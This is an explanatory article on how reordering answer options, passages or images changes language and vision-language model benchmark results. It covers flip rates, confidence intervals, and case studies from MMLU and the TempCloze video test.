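# Averaging over input orderings and reporting confidence intervals in evaluations of language and vision-language models

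## Why input order matters when decoding is deterministic

A language or vision-language model's benchmark score, usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly, depends partly on how the questions are laid out. The same model may pick a different answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered, even when decoding is deterministic, meaning that the evaluator has turned off random sampling. Many evaluators therefore present each question in several orders and report the average score with a confidence interval.

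An *item* is one test question with its correct answer and any accompanying text or images. An *ordering* is one arrangement of the parts of an item whose order should not matter. The *canonical order* is the ordering used in the published benchmark.

### From a question to a sequence of tokens

Before a model receives a question and its options, software joins them into a single text, the prompt, and cuts it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, in which the option "Budapest" becomes two tokens, "Buda" and "pest", and "Paris" becomes one. Images also become tokens, and Anthropic's *migration guide* for its Claude models warns developers that high-resolution images use more of them. Video usually enters as a series of still frames. For a test with six short clips per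 question, *TempCloze* (Pei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took 16 frames from each clip, so each prompt held 96 images.

Joining the parts of an input puts them in an order. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, write the prompt as $t(x, A_\sigma)$, where $x$ is the question and $A_\sigma$ is the set of options in the order $\sigma$. Each position in the list has a label, typically a letter from A to D, and the model only has to produce a label. The labels stay in place when the options are reordered. If the correct option, Paris, moves from second to fourth, the correct reply changes from B to D, so the evaluator has to translate each letter back into the option it stood for before checking whether the answer changed.

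### How order enters the computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks whose central operation, attention, updates each token's numerical representation by mixing in those of other tokens. Attention by itself ignores token order. Egressy and Stühmer start from this fact and identify two additions that make transformers sensitive to order.

One is the causal mask. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token can draw only on itself and on the tokens before it. With Budapest ahead of Paris, the representation of "Paris" absorbs something of "Budapest", while "Budapest" absorbs nothing of "Paris". Swap the two and the dependence runs the other way. The other addition is positional encoding, a signal that marks where a token stands or how far apart two tokens are. The weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ is

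$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(z_{ik})}, \qquad j \le i,$$

where the score $z_{ij}$ depends on the content of the two tokens and on their positions. A new ordering of the options changes which tokens appear in the sum, and it changes the positions inside $z$. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) follows the change onward: different weights give different representations, the next layer takes those as its input, and by the end the probabilities of the possible answers have moved as well. The algebra does not settle how far they move, or whether the answer changes.

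The *Set-LLM* design is good evidence that the attention mask and position encoding make a model sensitive to input order. Egressy and Stühmer numbered the tokens of every option from the same starting position, blocked attention between options, and proved that the resulting model's output cannot depend on the order of the options. Ordinary models have no such guarantee, and giving up left-to-right generation does not automatically remove the problem. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a model that scores a set of options without generating text. Its final scoring layers contain no position signal, but the paper predicts that reordering will still change the model's answers because an earlier part of the network encodes positions.

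It is partly predictable which input positions have the most influence. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) multiplied attention weights through a model's layers to estimate how much each input token influences the final position, where the model produces the next token. The causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens. Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards recent ones, as do the residual connections that carry each token's own representation forward. Together they often produce a U-shape, with the middle of the input weakest. The theory describes average influence and cannot be used to predict which option a model will choose on a given item. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found the U-shape when they moved a relevant document through a list of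 20, but on multiple-choice questions the first position generally did best. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports a similar result for very long lists: as the number of options grew, the models' choices shifted towards the front, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The shift persisted when the experimenters reversed the numbering of the options, which suggests that it was caused by position in the list rather than a preference for low numbers.

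Li and colleagues also measured the effect in current models. On MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, they placed the correct answer to every question under A, then under B, and so on, and compared the four scores. When the models were asked to answer directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step cut the first two gaps to 5.1 and 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. Li and colleagues report that models that write out long reasoning before answering were almost unaffected. Even when the gap between average scores is small, many individual answers can change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

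### Which orders should not matter

Answer options are the standard example of inputs whose order can affect a model's answer. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) extended the idea to other inputs in Facet-Probe, an audit of 18 models. The table includes the paper's categories and one more, the worked examples that evaluators often place before the real question in a prompt.

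| Reorderable input | What changes place | Typical number |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | which option stands under which label | 4 to 10 |
| Worked examples | solved questions ahead of the real one | 5 |
| Evidence passages | paragraphs in one flat list | 3 to 6 |
| Retrieved documents | whole documents from a search, in ranked order | 2 to 20 |
| Image sets | pictures that accompany one question | 2 to 6 |
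| Mixed material | text and images together | varies |

The assumption that order should not matter is wrong for some items. Moving an option that reads "both of the above" changes its meaning, and shuffling the images changes the correct answer to a question about "the second image". Paruchuri and colleagues screened for such references and excluded 52 of the 70 items drawn from Mantis-Eval, a test of reasoning over several images, but only 5 of 200 from the medical test MedFrameQA. Ranked documents are a less clear case, since a high rank suggests that the search system found the document relevant.

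Some tests examine order itself. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, scrambled 3,543 fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean into all 23 wrong orders and asked models to restore the right one. Averaging over those arrangements to cancel out order effects would make no sense.

### Temperature, and why a rerun adds so little

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from the tutorial *temperature and sampling*, the code fragment "def calculate_" might continue with "total" at 18%, "sum" at 12% and "area" at 9%. Software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can give different replies.

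Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. A temperature of $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At $T = 1$, "total" is 1.5 times as likely as "sum". At $T = 0.5$ the ratio is 2.25, and at $T = 0.1$ it is about 58. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches one. Greedy decoding always picks that token, and the corresponding setting is usually called "temperature zero".

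Evaluators have practical reasons to use temperature zero. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) found that Phi-4's accuracy at converting tree-structured expressions into text and back fell from 35.7% at temperature zero to 13.9% at temperature one, though this result covers only one model and one task. A more general reason is reproducibility, since anyone who repeats the run should get the same replies.

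A drawback of greedy decoding is that it hides how close a decision was. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 45% and Budapest 40% in one ordering, and 41% and 44% in another. With random sampling at $T = 1$, the share of Paris answers would fall by four points. With greedy decoding, the model would switch from always answering Paris to always answering Budapest. The same small shift in probabilities would have no effect on an item where the leading option is far ahead.

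Rerunning an identical prompt is nearly useless when decoding is deterministic, because the seed, the number that starts the random draws, has no effect. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) therefore planned four runs at each of three temperatures above zero but only one run for greedy decoding. An evaluator who reran 100 items ten times would have 1,000 rows of results, with each item's result repeated ten times. Treating them as 1,000 separate questions would wrongly shrink the stated uncertainty by a factor of about three ($\sqrt{10}$).

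Commercial services are not always deterministic, even at temperature zero. According to Anthropic's guide, that setting "never guaranteed identical outputs" on the company's earlier models. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, a request that sets any temperature other than the default returns an error, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that users of that model can no longer switch off the reasoning it generates before an answer. Some leading models therefore do not offer strictly deterministic decoding, so a change of answer between two orderings may be partly due to chance. Evaluators can estimate the effect of chance by repeating an identical input, which is called the *same-order control*.

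A new ordering is a new input, so even a deterministic model may answer it differently. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, used this to isolate the effects of layout. Twelve models answered 3,679 four-option items under greedy decoding, with the options in the original order and in five fixed shuffles. Parupudi also varied the prompt format and the method of extracting an answer, and recorded whether each model answered each item correctly in each configuration. Since the items and the models' weights stayed fixed, only the presentation could account for a changed result. Order had the smallest effect of the three. With the other choices held at their standard settings, models on average got 60% of items right under all six option orders, 40% under every prompt format and 31% under both extraction methods. Averaging over orders does not remove the effects of prompt format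 or answer extraction.

### Notation

Let $Y_{io}$ be the score for item $i$ under ordering $o$: 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A benchmark has $n$ items. Each item has $M$ possible orderings, of which the evaluator tries $K$. The order-averaged accuracy is

$$\bar{Y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{o=1}^{K} Y_{io}\right),$$

which means averaging over the orderings of each item first and over the items second.

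A prompt with $m$ distinct parts has $M = m! = m \times (m-1) \times \dots \times 1$ possible orderings. (Liusie and colleagues write this number as $K!$, with $K$ for the number of options.) Three options have 6 orderings, four have 24, five have 120, and ten have 3,628,800. Running 1,000 four-option items in every order takes 24,000 calls to the model, and a fifth option raises that to 120,000. So evaluators try a selection of orderings. Parupudi used $K = 6$, as did Paruchuri and colleagues. Egressy and Stühmer ran all 24 orders of four options, but only the first 24 of the 120 for a five-option benchmark.

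The choice of orderings can matter as much as their number. If the 120 orders of five options are listed alphabetically, as common software lists them, the first 24 all put the same option first. An average over those 24 would not measure the effect of moving that option.

### Standard error, confidence interval and three separate questions

A reported score would have come out somewhat differently if the evaluator had repeated the work with other random choices. The *standard error* is an estimate of how much: it is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the score over many imagined repetitions. A *confidence interval* is a range built by a procedure that would contain the true target in a stated share of those repetitions, usually 95%. The 95% describes the procedure's record over many uses, and any single interval either contains the target or misses it. Both ideas are empty until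 someone specifies what varies from one repetition to the next. In a benchmark run it could be any of three things. Four items in three orderings are enough to tell them apart:

| | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

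To measure how much the score varies when nothing changes, the evaluator would fill in one column again with identical prompts. Under strictly deterministic decoding, the column would be the same both times, so the variation would be zero.

To see how results vary with order, the evaluator keeps the items fixed and compares columns. Accuracy is 50% in all three, but the marks for items 2 and 3 change, so order affects individual items without changing the total. If the evaluator tries only a random sample of the possible orderings, the average has some uncertainty from that sampling. If the evaluator tries all of them ($K = M$) and decoding is deterministic, the order-averaged accuracy on these items is exact.

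The score also varies with the choice of items. The four rows are a sample of the questions that the benchmark's makers might have written, and another four would have given another score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data noise, distinguishes it from the prediction noise of random decoding, and notes that rerunning a fixed set of questions cannot measure it directly. It is often the largest of the three sources of variation. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) used greedy decoding, so repeated runs did not vary, and still found 95% intervals of about 6 percentage points either side of the score on benchmarks of 229 and 254 items. On benchmarks of more than 1,200 items, the figure was 3 points or less. Extra orderings cannot replace extra items here, because running 100 items in all 24 orders gives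 2,400 marks from only 100 questions.

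## Shuffled answer options on MMLU

Early evidence that a single ordering can mislead came largely from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). The benchmark has about 14,000 questions on subjects from abstract algebra to professional law. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so random guessing scores about 25%. In the original set-up, five worked examples come before each question.

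Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, found that more than 95% of the original MMLU items list their options in a logical sequence, such as numbers in rising order. Shuffling removes that sequence, and it breaks items in which one option refers to the others. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, drew 20 questions from each subject, 1,140 in all, and found 78 with an option such as "all of the above". That option was the correct answer to 41 of the 78 questions, and in 37 of those 41 it was option D.

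### The best and worst order for each question

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported accuracy gaps of 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst order. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, on three MMLU subjects and two other benchmarks. For each test, they reported the accuracy in the canonical order, then the lowest and highest accuracy that someone who knew the correct answers could produce by rearranging the options separately for each item. On a three-option test of logical deduction, InstructGPT scored 64.0% in the canonical order, 24.6% with the least favourable order for each item and 98.7% with the most favourable.

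Both ends of the 13-to-75 range come from the logical deduction test, which is not part of MMLU. GPT-4's gap there was 13.1 points and InstructGPT's was 74.1. The MMLU subjects fall in between:

| Model and subject | Canonical order | Worst order per item | Best order per item | Gap | Change from a vote over ten random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0% | 80.0% | 53.0 | 0.0 |
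| GPT-4, high school chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3% | 90.1% | 41.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, professional law | 66.1% | 53.4% | 78.2% | 24.8 | +1.2 |
| InstructGPT, abstract algebra | 33.0% | 2.0% | 72.0% | 70.0 | +5.0 |
| InstructGPT, high school chemistry | 44.8% | 16.3% | 82.8% | 66.5 | +1.0 |
| InstructGPT, professional law | 48.6% | 23.7% | 74.3% | 50.6 | +5.7 |

For the last column, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked each question in ten random orders, took the most frequent answer, and compared the resulting score with the score from the canonical order. GPT-4's scores changed little, although its best-minus-worst gaps on the same subjects ranged from 25 to 53 points.

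They suspected that order matters mainly when a model is undecided between two or three options, because a slight preference for certain positions can then settle the choice. When they asked the models whether more than one option could well be right, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive items. They gave no matching figure for the other items, so a general tendency to answer yes may explain part of this result. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) later provided better evidence in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, using answer probabilities read directly from 41 open-weight models. Given an item whose answer changed with the order and one whose answer did not, the first had the smaller probability gap between its top two options about 85% of the time.

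### Right in every order

Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, considered only the worst case among option orders. Using greedy decoding, they went through the possible orders of each item and stopped at the first wrong answer, so a four-option item counted as correct only if the model got it right in all 24 orders. They compared this *all-orders accuracy*, the share of items answered correctly in every order tried, with accuracy in the canonical order.

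On MMLU, the accuracy of the eleven language models fell by 24 to 35 percentage points. Llama-2-13B fell from 52.2% to 18.3%, Llama-2-70B from 64.7% to 33.2%, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 64.8% to 40.4%. Zong and colleagues also tested 13 vision-language models on four benchmarks of questions about images and found them sensitive to option order too. LLaVA-v1.5-13B fell from 72.3% to 58.4% on MMBench and from 61.5% to 19.0% on SEED-Bench. The older LLaVA-7B fell from 52.9% to 0.1% on a third benchmark.

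An all-orders accuracy of 18% is far better than guessing. Zong and colleagues describe many of these results as worse than random chance because they compare them with 25%, which is the chance level for a single order. A model that guessed afresh in every order would average 25%, but it would get all 24 orders right on only about one item in 280 trillion. A model that always answered A would also average 25% and would never get all 24 orders right.

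The study also tested whether aversion to one letter could explain the losses. Falcon-7B's accuracy rose from about 31% to 70.9% when every correct answer was under A, and dropped to 3.7% when every correct answer was under B. Llama-2-7B stayed above 25% wherever the correct answers were placed, yet its all-orders accuracy was 6.2%. Zong and colleagues conclude that the order of the wrong options matters as well as the position of the right one. The results support this conclusion but do not rule out a simple preference for one letter, since a model that favours A will also choose a tempting wrong option more often when it is under A.

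### Right before and after a shuffle

Gupta and colleagues set a lower bar. They made two shuffled copies of MMLU, ran ten open-weight models on the original and both copies, and gave credit for an item only if the model was right in the canonical order and in the shuffled one. If $Y_{i0}$ is the score on item $i$ in the canonical order and $Y_{ij}$ its score in shuffle $j$, their measure is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_{i0}\,Y_{ij}.$$

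By this count, Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3% and Falcon-40B-Instruct from 54.7% to 39.8%. The other eight models fell by amounts in between. Gupta and colleagues report the drops as percentages of the original score, so Falcon's 14.9-point drop appears as 27.2%. Scores fell more on problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, where Gemma-7B-Instruct fell from 38.9% to 22.2%.

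The measure counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in both the canonical order and a shuffled order. Since $Y_{i0}Y_{ij}$ can never exceed $Y_{i0}$, the measure can only equal or fall below accuracy in the canonical order, even for a model whose average accuracy rises after the shuffle. The drops are evidence of unstable answers, but they do not establish that changing the order lowers accuracy on average, which is what the paper's title suggests.

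### Why the gaps are so much larger than changes in the average

In the earlier worked example of four items in three orderings, accuracy was 50% in each ordering. Choosing the best ordering for each item would give 75%, with items 1, 2 and 3 correct, and choosing the worst would give 25%, with only item 1 correct. The best-minus-worst gap is therefore 50 points, even though average accuracy is the same in all three orderings.

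In general, choosing an order separately for each item gives a gap of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_o Y_{io}\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_o Y_{io}.$$

An item adds 1 to this difference of sums if it is right in some orderings and wrong in others, and otherwise adds nothing. The gap is therefore the *correctness flip rate*, the share of items that are right in some orderings tried and wrong in others. Comparing average scores means summing over items first and only then looking for the best and worst ordering:

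$$\max_o \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_{io}\;-\;\min_o \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_{io}.$$

This second gap cannot be larger than the first. It is usually much smaller, because a given ordering's gains on some items offset its losses on others.

How much smaller depends on the number of items. Suppose an evaluator gives every item its own random order. An item that the model gets right in a share $p_i$ of its orders adds $p_i(1-p_i)$ to the variance of the number of correct answers. That is zero for an item unaffected by order and at most 1/4 for any other. If the correctness flip rate is $f$, the standard deviation of the score is at most

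$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}.$$

GPT-4's gap on high school chemistry was 41.8 points. The subject has about 200 questions, so the score with randomly ordered options would have a standard deviation of at most 2.3 points. If the same share of answers flipped across all 14,000 MMLU questions, the standard deviation would be at most 0.3 points. Any systematic effect, such as a benefit from options in logical sequence, would be in addition to this random variation.

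Gaps computed item by item also widen with each added ordering. If a model had a 90% chance of answering each item correctly in each order, independently of the other orders, its average accuracy would stay at 90%, but the share of items it answered correctly in every order would be 81% with two orders, 66% with four and 8% with 24. In practice, a model's results on different orders of the same item are related, so all-orders accuracy falls more slowly. The widening gap is still a reason not to compare Zong and colleagues' losses over 24 orders directly with Gupta and colleagues' losses over two.

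### All 24 orders for four vendors' models

Later models score much higher on MMLU, so evaluators must now decide whether finding no order effect means the bias is gone. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, ran every ordering of the options on five MMLU subjects for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, at temperature zero. The 24,000 calls work out to 50 questions per subject for each model. Before half of the data had come in, Tamba published a cryptographic hash of a set of predictions so that any later change to them could be detected.

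Running every order helps separate the effect of position from that of difficulty. After a single shuffle, the items with the correct answer under D are different from those with the answer under A, and they may be harder. In one of Hanna and Feng's methods, GPT-4.1 mini scored one option at a time, so the order of the options could not affect the scores. Its accuracy was still only 77.4% on items with the answer under D, against 83.5% to 86.6% for the other letters. Excluding items whose correct answer was "all of the above" or similar raised the figure for D to 82.6%. Running all 24 orders puts each correct answer under each letter six times, so differences in difficulty between items cancel out.

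Tamba measures position bias with the chi-squared statistic and Cramér's V, which can both be computed from a table of right and wrong answer counts for each position of the correct option. The counts below are invented, but their totals match those for one model on one of Tamba's subjects, where 50 items in 24 orders give 1,200 answers, 300 for each position of the correct option.

| Correct answer under | Model at 80%: right | Model at 80%: wrong | Model at 98%: right | Model at 98%: wrong |
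|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 260 | 40 | 296 | 4 |
| B | 250 | 50 | 295 | 5 |
| C | 240 | 60 | 294 | 6 |
| D | 210 | 90 | 291 | 9 |

If position made no difference, the first model would have about 240 right and 60 wrong in every row. Chi-squared adds up the departures from those expected counts:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{\text{cells}}\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}.$$

Here chi-squared is 29.2. For a table of this shape, it would exceed 7.8 by chance only 5% of the time, so the test detects a bias. Chi-squared grows with the number of answers, so it is a poor measure of the bias's strength. Cramér's V corrects for that. With two columns, it is $V=\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$, where $N$ is the number of answers, and it ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association. The first model has a V of 0.16.

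The second model makes a tenth as many errors, spread across the four letters in exactly the same proportions. Its chi-squared is 2.4 and its V is 0.04, which is not statistically significant. This is the ceiling effect, in which a model that is nearly always right makes too few errors to show where they tend to fall.

Tamba reports these measures with bootstrap confidence intervals. A bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the existing data. Here, an evaluator would draw 50 questions at random from the 50, allowing repeats, recompute V, repeat this at least a thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Each question drawn should keep all 24 of its answers, because answers to the same question are related. This dependence also makes the 7.8 threshold only a rough guide. An interval wholly above zero is not in itself evidence of bias, because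 V cannot be negative and would be around 0.05 even with 1,200 independent answers and no bias.

Tamba could detect position bias only in models with accuracy between roughly 60% and 95%. Below that range, other difficulties obscured any bias, and above it there were too few errors. Within it, weaker models got steadily worse as the correct answer moved from A to D, which Tamba attributes to processing load. In a narrow band of stronger models, accuracy dropped only at D, which Tamba attributes to ambiguous content. Both explanations remain conjectures, because a chi-squared test can detect an uneven pattern but not its cause. Tamba's main conclusion is that the most advanced models score too high on standard MMLU for the test to detect bias, so a null result for them doesn't show that they are unbiased.

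The warning holds for a test on 50 questions, but only because the sample is small. If the percentages stay the same, chi-squared grows in proportion to the number of answers. With 200 questions, the model at 98% in the table would have a chi-squared of 9.5, and the test would detect its bias. Li and colleagues used about 14,000 questions, which gives a score of 90% a standard error of a quarter of a point. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the 3.6-point gap they found for GPT-5.2 between the best and worst positions of the correct answer.

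Similar accuracy across answer positions can hide order sensitivity, as near-perfect scores can. Hanna and Feng used cyclic rotation, which shifts every option by the same number of places so that the correct answer appears in each position once. They recorded the *answer flip rate*, the share of items whose chosen answer changes in at least one ordering tried. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Tamba's four models, scored 84.5%, well inside the detectable range. Its accuracy hardly depended on the position of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the four letters, but its answer changed on 22.5% of items. Some of those changes may be due to random variation in the hosted service. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, the standard deviation across letters fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the answer flip rate stayed at about 54%.

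Ok and colleagues proved why a test for position bias can come out negative even when a fifth of the answers depend on option order. When every option appears in every position equally often, a model that always gives the same answer to an item picks each letter equally often for that item. Any unevenness in the letters the model picks must therefore come from items whose answers change. Measured as a standard deviation, this unevenness equals the answer flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among the items that flip. If half of those items lean towards A and half towards D, most of the lean disappears from the total.

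Ok and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the answer flip rate from accuracy. Every item that flips must be wrong in at least one of its $K$ orderings, so with an order-averaged accuracy of $\bar{Y}$, the flip rate is at most $K(1-\bar{Y})$. At 98% accuracy, the limit is 8% of items over four rotations but 48% over all 24 orders, so a near-perfect average does not guarantee stable answers across many orders.

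### Whether order still matters for a strong model's score

There is little dispute that the order of answer options affects small models. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested two small Qwen3 models on MMLU and three similar tests, with the answer options in eight different orders. The 0.6-billion-parameter model changed its answer at least once on 77% of items, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did so on 55%.

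MMLU is going out of use for the strongest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several of them score above 90% and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU result. A score just above 90% would still fall inside Tamba's detectable range, so the claim that every frontier model lies beyond that range looks too strong.

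Harder tests give a better view of current models. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, put 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions to six general language models in eight orders: the original, its reverse and six random ones. Each model's average accuracy varied by only 1.1 to 2.6 points between its best and worst order. To see what lay beneath the averages, they counted the items that changed between the original order and its reverse. If $n_{CW}$ items go from correct to wrong and $n_{WC}$ from wrong to correct, accuracy changes by

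$$\frac{n_{WC}-n_{CW}}{n}.$$

GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers and gained 62, for a net gain of six, or about a third of a point. Another 52 answers changed from one wrong option to another, which does not affect accuracy. The total of 170 changed answers is a tenth of the test. If each of the 118 gains and losses had been a coin toss, a net change of about 11 would have been typical, so the net gain of six is not evidence that either order was better for the model overall. GLM-5.3-Flash changed 620 answers for a net gain of 26. Some of the changes may be due to chance rather than order. Paruchuri and colleagues' Facet-Probe audit measures this chance variation with a same-order control.

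There is a strong case that option order no longer matters for a headline score averaged over thousands of questions. When Hanna and Feng took a vote over four rotations of the options, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 84.5% to 85.4% and GPT-4.1 mini from 81.8% to 82.1%. Both changes are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of 1,140 questions, which was about two points either side of each score. The gaps that Li and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 come from placing every correct answer under the same letter, which no ordinary benchmark does. Most of such a gap averages out when the correct answers are spread over four letters.

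A small gap in one set-up does not guarantee a small gap in another. GPT-5.2's gap on English MMLU ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points depending on the prompt, and was largest with five worked examples that included reasoning steps. On a Chinese translation, Li and colleagues measured a gap of 20.8 points, compared with 3.6 in English with the same style of prompt, while DeepSeek-V4's gap in Chinese was only 2.2 points. Even a range of one or two points between orders can change which of two similar models comes first on a leaderboard, and reshuffling can have a larger effect on the score for a single subject with 100 or 200 questions.

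## Four clip orders at temperature zero in the TempCloze video test

In TempCloze, a benchmark by Pei and colleagues, a model sees the beginning and end of a short video and picks the missing middle from four clips. On the hardest questions, each of four models scored almost the same in all four clip orders, but changed its choice of clip at least once on 32.4% to 60.7% of the questions, depending on the model. Song and colleagues found the same pattern of steady scores and changing answers in text questions.

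### Choosing the missing middle

TempCloze contains 1,521 videos of 12 to 90 seconds, many of them long single shots or footage from body-mounted cameras. Pei and colleagues removed a stretch from the central half of each video, equal to 20% to 40% of the video's running time. They then built three questions around each gap, with the same correct clip but different wrong clips.

| Question type | What it tests | Wrong clips |
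|---|---|---|
| Semantic | what happens | three other parts of the video, none overlapping the gap |
| Alignment | when it happens | the gap shifted earlier by half its length, shifted later by half its length, or widened on both sides |
| Progression | how it unfolds | the correct footage reversed, with its parts rearranged, or with one short piece repeated |

All the clips come from the same video, so a model can't reject the wrong ones by their scenery. Human annotators scored 97% on 100 videos, even though a question counted as correct only if two annotators both got it right. The best model on the full test, ByteDance's Seed1.8, scored 88.6%.

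Pei and colleagues ran the order experiment on TempCloze-Hard, which has 450 questions about the 150 videos with the most errors across models. They tested four models at temperature zero, presenting each question with the candidate clips in four of the 24 possible orders. The beginning and end of the video stayed the same, as did the order of frames within each clip. Pei and colleagues do not say which four orders they used, so the correct clip may not have appeared equally often in each position.

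### Steady scores, unsteady choices

| Model | Order-averaged accuracy | Gap between best and worst order | Correctness flip rate | Answer flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 3.8 points | 40.2% | 55.4% |
| Seed1.6 | 64.1% | 2.7 points | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8% | 3.1 points | 34.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.9% | 1.8 points | 25.9% | 60.7% |

Pei and colleagues write that accuracy changed little, "with variance below 4 points for every model". The 4-point figure matches the gap between the best and worst order, although in statistics variance means the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation of the four scores was 0.8 to 1.5 points. Accuracy changed this little only when the three question types were pooled. On the 150 Progression questions alone, the gap was 10.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.1 for Qwen3.5-397B, which also had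 a 10.1-point gap on Alignment.

The difference between the two flip rates is the share of questions on which a model switched only between wrong clips. This share was 34.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.4% for Seed1.6.

Such changes can make up the majority when a model is mostly guessing. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the options changed 40% to 99% of answers about breast scans, mostly from one wrong answer to another. The 99% figure is a poor measure of order sensitivity because that model mainly switched to a filler option that was not on the original list.

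High flip rates also occur outside TempCloze's hard questions. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) reports a flip rate of 63.5% on 369 three-option questions about videos. That test covered all six possible orders, so no untested order could raise the figure for those questions and models. Pei and colleagues tried only four of 24 orders, so testing more could have raised their rates but not lowered them.

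The TempCloze experiment had no same-order control, so some of the flips may be repeat-run noise. Seed1.6 also scored higher on the hard subset (64.1%) than on the full test (45.9%), while the other three models scored lower on the hard subset, as expected. Pei and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two runs may have used different settings. That would not undermine a comparison between orders within one run, but it makes Seed1.6's absolute scores hard to interpret.

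### How flips cancel

The following invented example shows the clips that a model picks for four Alignment questions.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Video 2 | correct | too wide | correct | too wide |
| Video 3 | too early | correct | too early | correct |
| Video 4 | too early | too late | too wide | too wide |
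| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Between the first order and the second, the model goes from right to wrong on video 2 and from wrong to right on video 3, so its score stays at 50%. Its choice changes on three of the four videos, an answer flip rate of 75%. The correctness flip rate is 50%, because the model picks a different clip for video 4 but is wrong both times.

Real flips rarely balance so exactly, but the small movement in the averages is about what one would expect from flips that favour no particular order. If no order is better overall and the flips on different questions are unrelated, the standard deviation of the scores should be at most $0.50\sqrt{f/n}$, the limit given earlier for shuffled MMLU questions. With four orders it should also be at least about $0.43\sqrt{f/n}$, because a question that flips is right in one, two or three of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with $f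 = 0.402$ and $n = 450$, the expected range is 1.3 to 1.5 points, and the reported figure is 1.5. For the other three models, the expected values are between 1.0 and 1.4, and the reported figures are 0.8 to 1.2.

Unrelated flips fit the scores less well for some individual question types. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on Semantic questions had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, while unrelated flips would give at most 2.2. Qwen3.5-397B's scores on Progression questions had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, compared with at most 2.5 from unrelated flips. These are two of the largest discrepancies among twelve combinations of model and question type, so they only weakly suggest that some orders really were better for some question types.

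Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, give a real case in which gains and losses balanced exactly. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 reasoning questions correctly, and again 39 after they relabeled the options without moving them. Five correct answers became wrong, five wrong answers became correct, and one wrong answer changed to a different wrong answer. Repeating the original prompt unchanged altered four answers, so chance may explain some of the eleven changes. Satla and Nagaraj chose the example after seeing the results, so it may not be typical.

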